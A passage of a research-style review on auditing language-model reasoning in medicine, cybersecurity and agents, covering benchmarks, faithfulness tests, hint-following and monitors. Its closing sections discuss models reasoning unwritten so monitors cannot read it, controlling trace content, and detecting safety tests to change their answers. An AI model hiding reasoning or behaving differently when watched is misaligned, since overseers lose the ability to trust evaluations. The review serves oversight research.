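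Xu and colleagues also examined their score's mistakes on one set of questions. Compared with counting agreement, the score flagged 68 more wrong answers but also 53 more right ones. In 14 of those 53 cases, the traces did contradict each other even though the final answer was right, so an auditor interested in soundness might still want to see them. A person reviewing all 121 answers would find a wrong one about every 1.8 reviews, while a system that automatically discarded them would lose 53 right answers.

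## Audits of medical reasoning

Medical schools graded trainees' reasoning separately from their answers before language models could write out reasoning, because a student can name the right disease without understanding the case. Researchers now grade models in similar ways. Recent models often reach the right diagnosis and sometimes do better than physicians, but they also leave out steps that patients' safety depends on. In one large test, their reasoning traces rarely mentioned changes to the patient's details.

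### What a clinical rubric scores

A clinical rubric lists what good reasoning about a patient should contain and sets a rule for awarding marks. For example, a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back could have a tear in the aorta. An exam question might ask only for that diagnosis. A rubric would also give marks for a short summary of the case, a *differential diagnosis* (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), the evidence for and against each condition, the choice of tests and the treatment plan.

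R-IDEA, the revised version of the IDEA tool for hospital admission notes, scores the summary, the differential, the explanation and the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues point out that it measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. That may be a fair stand-in for a trainee's actual reasoning, but it is a weaker one for a model's, because a model's written reasoning may be unfaithful.

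A *script concordance test* is narrower and measures how a new fact changes someone's opinion. A test-taker might consider a blood clot in the lung as the cause of a woman's breathlessness, learn that she took a 12-hour flight yesterday, and rate how much more or less likely the clot now seems, from −2 to +2. The score depends on how well the ratings match those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by McCoy and colleagues with 750 such items. Even reasoning models scored well below their usual results on multiple-choice exams. They tended to overreact to new facts, choosing −2 and +2 too often and seldom choosing the neutral rating.

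Other instruments compare a model's reasoning with a reference. MedR-Bench takes its references from published case reports, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment planning. The models' reasoning steps were mostly accurate, but the models often skipped critical steps. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions for which medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning.

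Automatic grades matched those of human experts much more closely when the grader had the expert reasoning to compare against. Human experts gave the traces of 12 models average scores from 0.45 to 0.76. When a language model graded the same traces without the expert reasoning, it gave every model between 0.82 and 0.91, and its scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27). With the expert reasoning, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. Grading with GPT-4o-mini took about 52 minutes, compared with 62 hours for the experts.

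In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, giving graders only the final answer did little to help them find errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. A worked solution gives graders more to check against because it also lists the steps the reasoning should contain. But the grader still has to be capable. When Zhou and colleagues gave graders the same expert reasoning, large graders scored one model's traces between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models scored them between 0.70 and 0.89.

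REACT-AI, the newest of these instruments, has no results yet. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this 13-item rubric, which covers gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient and reflecting on one's own thinking. Graders score each item from 1 to 3, using a written description of what to look for at each score. One item separates the most likely diagnosis from the one a doctor must not miss.

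Agha and colleagues plan to compare six developers' models, with and without extended reasoning, against expert clinicians and medical students on five urgent cases. Models will then grade answers to 100 more cases, but only if their agreement with trained human examiners reaches a kappa of 0.60, slightly above the 0.56 that clinicians reached with an earlier version of the grading tool. No model will grade answers from its own family. The clinicians who wrote the original seven cases dropped two because they couldn't agree on an ideal answer, so the five human-graded cases exclude the kind on which good doctors disagree. Results are expected in winter 2027.

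| Instrument | What it scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA | Summary, differential, explanation and alternatives in an admission note | Changes across a series of records, and whether confidence fits the evidence |
| Script concordance test | Change of opinion after a new fact | Any written argument |
| MedR-Bench | Match with reasoning from case reports | Sound reasoning that takes a different route |
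| MedThink-Bench | Match with experts' step-by-step reasoning | Medical images and long patient records |
| REACT-AI | Thirteen items, from taking a history to recognising uncertainty | Communication with patients and colleagues |

None of the five tests faithfulness, and Agha and colleagues state that REACT-AI does not try to.

They are also poorly suited to records that build up over months, in which a later note can overrule an earlier one. If a March note records that a patient started a blood thinner and a June note records that it was stopped, a model could report both events in the right order and still list the drug as current. TIMER-Eval, a benchmark for long patient records, tests whether models keep events in order and identify trends. According to Jiang and colleagues, it does not test whether they recognise that a later entry has replaced an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues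 also cite Du and colleagues (2026), who found that models handling clinical documents kept the original level of certainty in fewer than half of cases, sometimes turning a "possible" finding into a definite one.

### Strong final diagnoses and weak differentials

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models worked through each case in stages, seeing the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results, and answering questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students marked the responses against the manual's answer key.

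The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis. They often failed more than 80% of the differential questions, counting any response that was not completely right as a failure. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and narrow them down.

The failure rate exaggerates the gap between final and differential diagnosis, because a differential is a list of conditions and a final diagnosis is usually just one. If a model judges each of ten listed conditions correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets the whole list right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). On the study's accuracy measure, which appears to give partial credit, the gap was about 21 percentage points, which is still a clear weakness. But a response fails for including a wrong condition as well as for omitting a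 right one, so the failure rate alone can't show that the models settled on a diagnosis too early.

The researchers also left optional reasoning settings switched off, so some models probably performed below their best. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are no longer the strongest available. Models optimised for reasoning did better than the others, which suggests the weakness may shrink as models improve.

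No physicians took the same test, so the results can't show whether the models' differentials were worse than a doctor's. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in a *Science* study summarised by Jiang and colleagues, did compare an advanced model with several hundred physicians. Their five experiments covered writing a differential, presenting the reasoning, deciding what to rule out at triage, estimating probabilities and planning treatment. They also compared second opinions from the model and from physicians on real cases at a hospital emergency department. The model matched or exceeded the physicians on triage from written information and on reasoning under uncertainty.

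The two findings are compatible because a model can leave many differentials incomplete by the standard of an answer key and still do better than most physicians, who leave things out too. The comparison with physicians is more useful to a hospital deciding whether a model would improve on current care, while the results by stage are more useful for deciding which parts of its work to check. But Brodeur and colleagues tested their model only on text, so the study doesn't show how it would compare with a doctor who can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe.

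### Why a dangerous omission should cap the score

Jiang and colleagues also report a study by Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) that weighted each criterion by its importance. Clinicians wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 criteria in total. Frontier models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of the safety-critical ones, which carried the highest weight (five). More than half of the safety-critical criteria were not met by any model. Models failed, for example, to send a patient for emergency care and to warn against a treatment that was unsafe for that patient.

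The result shows that a model can meet a high share of the criteria and still make the omissions most likely to hurt someone. Five hard scenarios are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice. The critical criteria may also have been harder to meet, so the models don't necessarily treat safety as less important.

Averaging scores across criteria can hide a critical omission. In a hypothetical example, a patient describes a sudden, very severe headache, which can mean bleeding in the brain. The rubric has 20 simple criteria worth one point each, such as using plain language, and four critical ones worth five points each. A reply that meets every criterion except the critical one about going to an emergency department scores 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. If all the criteria counted equally, it would score 96%.

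Larger weights don't solve the problem. If each critical criterion is worth w points, a reply that misses one of the four scores

(20 + 3w) / (20 + 4w)

This falls as w grows, but as long as the four critical criteria have equal weight, a reply that could leave a patient with a brain haemorrhage at home still gets at least 75% of the marks.

The trouble is that an average lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another. That is reasonable for most criteria, since a slightly disorganised reply with good advice may be as useful as a tidy one with less detail. But clear wording does nothing for a patient who needed an ambulance. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety-critical omission cap the score, however well the response does elsewhere. If A is the weighted average and c is the cap,

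score = A if the response meets every critical criterion, and the smaller of A and c otherwise

With a cap of 40%, the headache reply scores 40%. The cap has to be below the pass mark to affect the decision.

Existing composite scores don't work this way, even when their designers want to penalise uneven performance. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and used the area of the resulting shape as the score. If the five accuracies are r₁ to r₅ in order around the chart, the area as a share of the maximum is

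(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

The area score barely distinguishes a model that is right 80% of the time in all five domains (0.64) from one that is perfect in four and always wrong on differential diagnosis (0.60). The score also depends on the order of the domains around the chart. A model with two zeros and three perfect results scores 0.40 if the zeros are adjacent and 0.20 if they are not. In practice, the 21 models ranked almost the same by area score as by overall accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

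REACT-AI averages the item scores within each of its four groups, adds the four averages and converts the total to a percentage. A response would score 92% if it got the lowest mark on the item about diagnoses a doctor must not miss and full marks on the other 12 items.

Broad ratings can hide the same weakness. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to rate models' reasoning on four tasks predicting deaths and hospital readmissions. On all four, the ratings for clinical accuracy and safety were lower than those for reasoning and completeness. The widest gap, 2.80 against 3.93 out of five, was for predicting readmission from discharge notes. A single average would make that reasoning look safer than the clinicians thought it was.

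A grader's mistake on one critical criterion can cap the score of a good response. If a rubric has eight critical criteria and the grader wrongly marks each as missed 5% of the time, independently, about 34% of faultless responses will be capped (1 − 0.95⁸). A person should therefore check that the response really missed the criterion whenever a cap applies, and the audit should report the number of capped responses separately from the average score. Clinicians also need to decide which criteria are critical before they see any responses. Jiang and colleagues recommend the cap as a design choice but have not tested it.

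### Whether traces follow the patient's details

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues used perturbation tests to check whether a model's reasoning trace depends on the question and affects the answer. They ran 14 models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and made 30 kinds of edit. Seventeen kinds changed the trace, for example by deleting a step or altering a number, and the other 13 changed the question, for example by altering the patient's age or sex, turning "reports" into "does not report", or replacing "mild" with "severe".

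The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer. Acetazolamide may well remain the best of the four options, but the new trace still discussed acute mountain sickness, which the question no longer mentioned.

Xu and colleagues counted how often this happened across 10,615 edits to age, sex, severity or negation. The count covers only the 11 open-weight models because the researchers had not stored the edited traces of the three commercial ones. They counted a trace as registering the edit if it contained the new word or, for negations, any negative phrase.

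| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace registered the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Trace did not register the edit** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% doesn't depend much on the word-matching rule. When a language model judged whether each trace had used the edited detail, the figure was 74.3%. Across models, it ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, whose traces may have been too short to reflect the edits.

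Two board-certified clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions without knowing which model had answered them. They never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the right answer. For 98.5% of the questions, both thought the original answer still held or the case was ambiguous. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually acceptable, and leaving the edit out of the trace can be acceptable too. If a question asks how a drug works and the edit changes the patient's age from 35 to 75, an expert might see no reason to mention it. The 72.9% therefore includes both traces that discuss the wrong condition and traces that leave out an irrelevant detail, so it is not a rate of errors or of unfaithful traces.

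The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the trace didn't include the edit are harder to defend. They account for about 85% of the changed answers (16.6 out of 19.5). The original answer was usually still acceptable, but something in the edited question led the model to change it.

The clinicians also rated 75 changed answers for clinical harm. One judged 17.3% harmful and the other 33.3%, and both judged the same ten answers (13.3%) harmful. Because the sample is small, the true share that both would call harmful could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. In one example, a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received a non-urgent answer after a demographic detail was changed.

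Damaging the trace had little effect on accuracy. Across five kinds of edit, average accuracy moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made little difference, with a median change of −0.4 points across nine models. Xu and colleagues call the traces "decorative", meaning that the written reasoning does not drive the choice of answer. They don't claim that the traces are misleading or useless to a reader.

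That conclusion holds better for these questions than for medical reasoning in general. The models still had the question when they continued from a damaged trace, so they could solve it again. Some of the damage was also slight: one edit inserted a neutral sentence, and another changed a randomly chosen number, which could have been a step label under the published rule. A treatment plan built from a long record might depend on the written steps much more than a multiple-choice answer does, but the study included no free-text tasks of that kind.

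A further limitation is that none of the models is close to the current frontier. The 11 open-weight models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the two models trained for reasoning, the rates at which neither the trace nor the answer reflected an edit were 50.9% and 79.5%, so reasoning training did not reliably remove the problem at this size.

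The public test sets may also be a problem. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. They attribute the drop to sensitivity to the options' positions, but a model that simply favoured one position could not have scored 77.3% in the original order. Memorised answer letters or a scoring fault would explain the drop better, and either would justify repeating the audit on unpublished cases.

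### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., March 2026) tested three larger commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They called a step causal if the answer changed, which happened for only 10–12% of steps.

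The other 90% may still have been relevant. One question describes a baby with "recurrent bacterial infections", silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. If the quoted words are blacked out, a later sentence still mentions his bacterial infections. Without either mention, the hair and the blood cells would still point to the same disease. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection.

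The method also removes evidence from the question and lets the model write a new trace, so it measures how much the answer depends on one clue. A well-supported diagnosis should often stay the same without that clue. But if the model still named the rare disease when the question didn't mention infections, hair or blood cells, its explanation would be much harder to believe.

Afolabi and colleagues' figures also show that removing reasoning steps spoiled more answers than it corrected, although they report the opposite and take it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For ChatGPT-5, a removal corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, but the model had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so about 2.5 answers were corrected and 4.6 spoiled per 100 questions. The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models, and accuracy fell for all three.

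Hints had a much clearer effect. When the prompt included a line like "Hint: the correct answer is B" and B was wrong, the models chose B 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65–74 percentage points. A flat statement that an answer is correct is an unusually strong hint, so these rates may not apply to a colleague's tentative suggestion. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the study's word search found no mentions by ChatGPT-5 or Gemini. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

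### How explanations affect clinicians

In most hospitals a clinician would read the model's output before acting on it, so the value of an explanation depends partly on how it affects the clinician's judgement. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this effect with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

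| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong advice that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the top choice, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

A range in the last column means that the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that written steps help radiologists judge when to trust or overrule the advice.

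The results support only part of that explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those who saw a ranked list, but no more often than those who got little or no explanation. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. This could explain much of their 7.2-point advantage over radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis.

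The researchers tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, against 77.6% without AI. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it may miss some real benefit.

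The ranked-list result is worrying for rubric design because clinical rubrics reward a broad differential. Radiologists who received a ranked list followed GPT-4's first choice in 63–80% of the cases where it was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was sometimes further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage readers from considering others. However, GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from how convincing those mistakes were. A rubric can still reward a good differential, but the score doesn't show that giving a doctor the list will help.

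Errors in GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning seem to have made little difference to the radiologists. When its diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. Agreeing was the right decision in both cases, and the radiologists may have reached the diagnosis independently from the scan. But nothing in these figures suggests that they treated the errors as a warning, so a hospital can't assume that its staff will notice faulty reasoning when the diagnosis is right.

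Patients have even less basis for judging a model's advice. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three commercial models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for medical accuracy (4.03 out of 5) and Gemini lowest (3.49). The lay readers found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand and ChatGPT-5's the hardest, but they trusted all three models about equally.

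GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those it advised. Agha and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial with a similar pattern. A language model working alone scored 16% higher than physicians on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, but giving physicians access to the model did not improve their scores. All the radiologists' cases came from a published series of image challenges, and GPT-4 is an old model.

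## Audits in cybersecurity and of AI agents

Computer systems log their activity, so a security auditor can often check each claim in a reasoning trace against a specific record. A clinician judging a diagnosis rarely has such definite evidence. Logs matter even more for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, because the logs record what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

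### Tying each claim to a log entry

In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out how far an attack has progressed. They ran 29 attacks on simulated systems and collected computer, application and network logs. Each of the 216 test items is an extract from these logs, called a window. The model decides whether the window shows the preparation, execution or result of an attack, or contains too little evidence to tell.

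In one example, an application log records a request to read the file that lists user accounts, followed by a success code. These entries show only that the request reached the application. If the computer's log also shows the command running, and the network log shows account records in the reply, the right label is "result".

The model has to cite log entries for every claim it makes. Software then splits the trace into reasoning units, each a single claim that a grader can check, such as "the server ran the command". Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare each unit with the window and with reference reasoning that people have reviewed. Fixed rules turn their judgments into a score:

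unit score = g × (the product of five marks from 0 to 1)

The marks cover, among other things, whether the cited entries support the claim and whether the claim goes beyond them. The value of g is 0 if the unit contains a *critical error* and 1 otherwise. A critical error is a severe mistake about the evidence, a contradiction of something visible in the window, or reliance on evidence from outside the window.

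A trace counts as unreliable if either grader flags even one critical error or invalid citation. To pass, it must also average at least 0.33 per unit, cover at least half of the key conditions for the stage judgment, and reach 0.45 on the harmonic mean of those two figures. An error can count against a trace even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, so a false remark on a side issue can fail a trace whose main argument is sound.

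Across eight models, 243 of 540 correct predictions (45%) came with unreliable reasoning.

| Model | Correct predictions out of 216 | Correct with unreliable reasoning | Share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 13 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 28 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59 | 25 | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73 | 36 | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57 | 30 | 53% |
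| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 56 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 32 | 62% |

Guessing among four labels would get about 54 predictions right, and four of the models got no more than 59. Many of their correct predictions may have been luck, which would explain the poor reasoning behind them. Luck is a weaker explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model. In one window, it correctly chose "execution" but treated the start of new processes as direct evidence that the attacker's commands had run, although no such commands were visible. None of its 26 correct "execution" predictions had reliable reasoning.

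People who reviewed 352 of the traces agreed with the automatic verdict 89.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. Because they applied the same rules as the software, their agreement shows that the software follows the rules, not that an analyst would reject every trace that fails them. The grading was also not blind to the answer, because the reference reasoning explains the right label. This may partly explain why 55% of correct predictions had reliable reasoning, compared with 27% of wrong ones.

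The models' overconfidence may matter more than any of these rates to someone responding to an attack. Every model named a definite stage for at least half of the windows that contained too little evidence to identify one. Wang and colleagues tried majority voting on the two smallest models, but it did not consistently improve accuracy.

For each of 96 log windows, GPT-5.4 received the same condensed entries either as a flat list or grouped by how they related to one another. Grouping raised its accuracy from 29% to 50% and cut the share of traces with critical errors from 40% to 17%. Some of the unreliable reasoning therefore came from the layout of the logs, which a security team can change without changing the model.

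### A reviewer with a veto

*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws in source code and audits the reasoning behind its own verdicts. It uses four agents. The first marks and ranks suspicious lines. For each line, the second follows the relevant data through the rest of the code. The third argues that an attacker could exploit the suspected flaw, then argues that the code is safe, and gives a verdict. The fourth audits that verdict and can overturn it, but only by naming a specific fault in the reasoning that undermines the verdict.

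In one case, the third agent concluded that a command could overflow its fixed-size buffer because the command included file names of unknown length. The auditor objected that the function writing the command had an explicit size limit and that nothing in the collected code exceeded it, and changed the verdict to "not vulnerable". All four agents run on DeepSeek-V3.1, so the auditor may misunderstand code in the same ways as the agent it reviews.

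The test set, PrimeVul, has 435 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. With two clues per function, the auditor overturned 186 of 870 verdicts, correctly in 105 cases (56.5%) and wrongly in 81. Nearly all of these changes were from "vulnerable" to "safe", so the auditor removed about 105 false alarms but also dismissed about 81 real flaws.

Fang and colleagues compare the 56.5% of vetoes that were right with a random baseline of 50%, but their figures imply a lower baseline. Before the audit, the system had called about 565 functions vulnerable, of which about 265 were repaired versions. A random veto would therefore have been right about 47% of the time, so the auditor beat chance by about ten percentage points.

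The number of pairs with both verdicts right rose from 94 to 122, but random vetoes would have produced much of this gain. The system had flagged both functions as vulnerable in about 206 pairs, and clearing one of the two at random has an even chance of making the pair right. Vetoing 186 "vulnerable" verdicts at random would have raised the total to about 109.

When the system passed on only one clue per function, the audit lowered the number of correct pairs by one. The vetoes were no less accurate (80 of 140 were right), but a correct veto completes a pair only if the other verdict is also right. Fang and colleagues attribute the result to limited evidence, since the code collected for one clue covered 71% of the places that the real repairs changed, compared with 79% for two clues. A loss of one pair in 435 is too small to call harm, but the audit brought no benefit on this measure.

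Wrong vetoes were most common for three kinds of flaw: writing outside a memory buffer, reading outside one, and using a pointer that points to nothing. These flaws typically depend on a missing check. The collected evidence lists only code that exists, so the third agent had to infer the danger from what was missing, and the auditor tended to dismiss that inference as speculation. Graders of mathematics often pass an argument with a missing step, whereas this auditor's difficulty with missing elements led it to reject correct conclusions.

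The share of vetoes that are correct also depends on how common flaws are. Half the functions in the paired test are vulnerable, compared with about 3% in PrimeVul as a whole. Suppose the system examined 10,000 functions, 300 of them vulnerable, and erred at the same rates as in the paired test. The auditor would make about 2,340 correct vetoes and 56 wrong ones. About 98% of its vetoes would be correct, but it would still dismiss 27% of the real flaws that the earlier agents had found. Developers would still face about 3,570 false alarms alongside 151 real flaws. The actual rates would differ, because ordinary safe functions are probably easier to clear than repaired versions of vulnerable ones.

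### Reasoning under a strict false-alarm limit

People who receive that many false alarms may stop reading them, so some detectors have to keep false alarms at 1% or less. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasoning helps models detect unsafe text and hallucinations under such a limit. Hallucinations here meant answers that the supplied documents didn't support. Each model classified every item both with and without reasoning first.

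Reasoning generally raised overall accuracy. But with the cut-off set so that at most 1% of safe texts triggered an alarm, a specially trained Llama model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught 30.6% with its reasoning switched off and 16.8% with it on.

A more accurate detector can do worse at a strict limit, as an invented example shows. A detector scores each message from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator chooses a cut-off. The test has 1,000 harmless messages and 200 harmful ones.

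| Detector and cut-off | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, 0.5 | 200 | 140 |
| With reasoning, 0.5 | 100 | 170 |
| Without reasoning, 0.9 | 10 | 80 |
| With reasoning, 0.999 | 10 | 30 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, reasoning raises the detector's accuracy from 78% to 89%. A 1% limit on false alarms, however, allows only ten. Without reasoning, most false alarms have middling scores such as 0.6 or 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.9 removes them and still catches 80 of the harmful messages. With reasoning, the detector makes fewer mistakes but assigns them near-certain scores. Removing 90 of its 100 false alarms requires a cut-off so high that the detector also misses most of the harmful messages.

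Chegini and colleagues found this pattern in the models' scores. In one trace, the "unsafe" score for a safe text rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its reasoning. On average, scores for wrongly flagged texts rose steadily during the reasoning.

Reasoning does help under strict limits on false alarms when it produces very few of them at the ordinary cut-off. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at that cut-off. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging each item's scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, though this requires running the model twice. On the other hallucination sets, the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly, and on several sets of safety questions it caught nothing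 at the 1% limit.

The tested models are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the effect may have changed. The risk is still relevant to anyone who uses a reasoning model to monitor an agent. If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate checked 100,000 actions a day, 50 of them harmful, reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms with or without reasoning. At the Llama model's detection rates, the monitor would catch 20 of the harmful actions without reasoning and seven with it.

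### Recording what an agent did and why

An auditor who reads only an agent's text can miss what the agent did. A hospital agent might write that it will confirm a child's weight with a nurse, then order a drug for the child without messaging the nurse. The written plan is sensible, and the auditor can tell only from the action log that the agent didn't follow it.

In *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), Edward Chang and Emily Chang propose a standard record that links an agent's reasoning to its actions. Each record holds a claim and its type, the evidence for it and the credibility of the sources, the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim, the objections, and whatever is still missing. It also holds the verdict, any checks that failed, the version of the rules that applied, later revisions, and the actions other parts of the system took in response.

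Claims are sorted by type because different types need different evidence. For example, the claim that patients who took a drug recovered sooner needs data about patients, while the claim that the drug made them recover sooner also needs a reason to rule out other causes.

The central rule is "no durable state change without a TRACE record". An agent can't store a memory or start a plan until a valid record with a verdict exists. If the record is incomplete or unreadable, the system must withhold the action. Nobody can edit an old record. Corrections appear as new revisions, so an investigator can still see what information the agent had at the time.

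The system doesn't have to act on a favourable verdict, because the part that controls the action applies its own policy. In an invented example, a model predicts with confidence that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but its reliability scores suggest that the situation is unfamiliar. The system puts the plan on hold, requests a drone observation, revises the record and approves a different route. Chang and Chang leave a test of the complete system to future work.

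They also say that a record's scores show how far it complies with a declared policy, meaning a particular version of the required checks, weights and thresholds. The scores don't measure the quality of the reasoning, for which they think no objective single number exists. Suppose a hospital's policy requires two sources for a patient's weight. A record citing one accurate measurement would fail, while a record citing two notes that repeat the same mistake could pass. If the hospital changed the policy, the scores could change even if the reasoning stayed the same.

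Compliance scores are still useful for checking whether the agent met a requirement that people set in advance. They don't establish faithfulness, because a model may fill in the evidence field after choosing an action for another reason.

### Why traces may become less informative

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

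In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how such oversight might weaken. The institute then tracked the properties this oversight depends on while testing new models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

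One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Models therefore have to write out their reasoning, where a monitor could read it, for fewer tasks. The result doesn't show how much reasoning they leave unwritten in ordinary work.

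OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to how developers build models. Its two indirect measures are how well a model reasons without a trace and how much it can control what its trace contains. Models that predict text better before further training also reason better without a trace, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

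The institute tested models' control over their reasoning by giving them explicit instructions about it, and 凤凰网 notes that there are no figures for how often anything similar happens in real use. Models also had difficulty sustaining this control in very long traces, so a long trace from an agent may still be informative, especially alongside a log of its actions.

### When a model suspects a test

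Audit results are useful only if the model behaves in real use as it did in the audit. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI saying that newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. The UK institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

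The effect on an audit can be large. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, t its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and u its rate in the others. The audit observes

observed rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose the observed rate is 1% and the model recognises 90% of the cases. If recognition makes no difference, u is also 1%, but if the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 10% of cases and u is 10%. The same audit result is therefore compatible with rates of misbehaviour in real use that differ tenfold, even if the unrecognised cases resemble real use perfectly. If the model recognises every case, the observed rate cannot be used to estimate u.

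Reading the traces can narrow the range. An auditor can compare the model's behaviour in cases where it wrote that it might be in a test with its behaviour in the other cases. The comparison is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and the cases that look artificial may also be harder or easier than the rest.

More realistic tests should help, since inconsistent data or implausible tool replies can reveal a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs automated agents that look for misbehaviour. Internal use involves real work, so it contains fewer cues that suggest a test, but an AI company's staff may ask for different things than a hospital or a security team would.

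## Designing an audit and setting a pass mark

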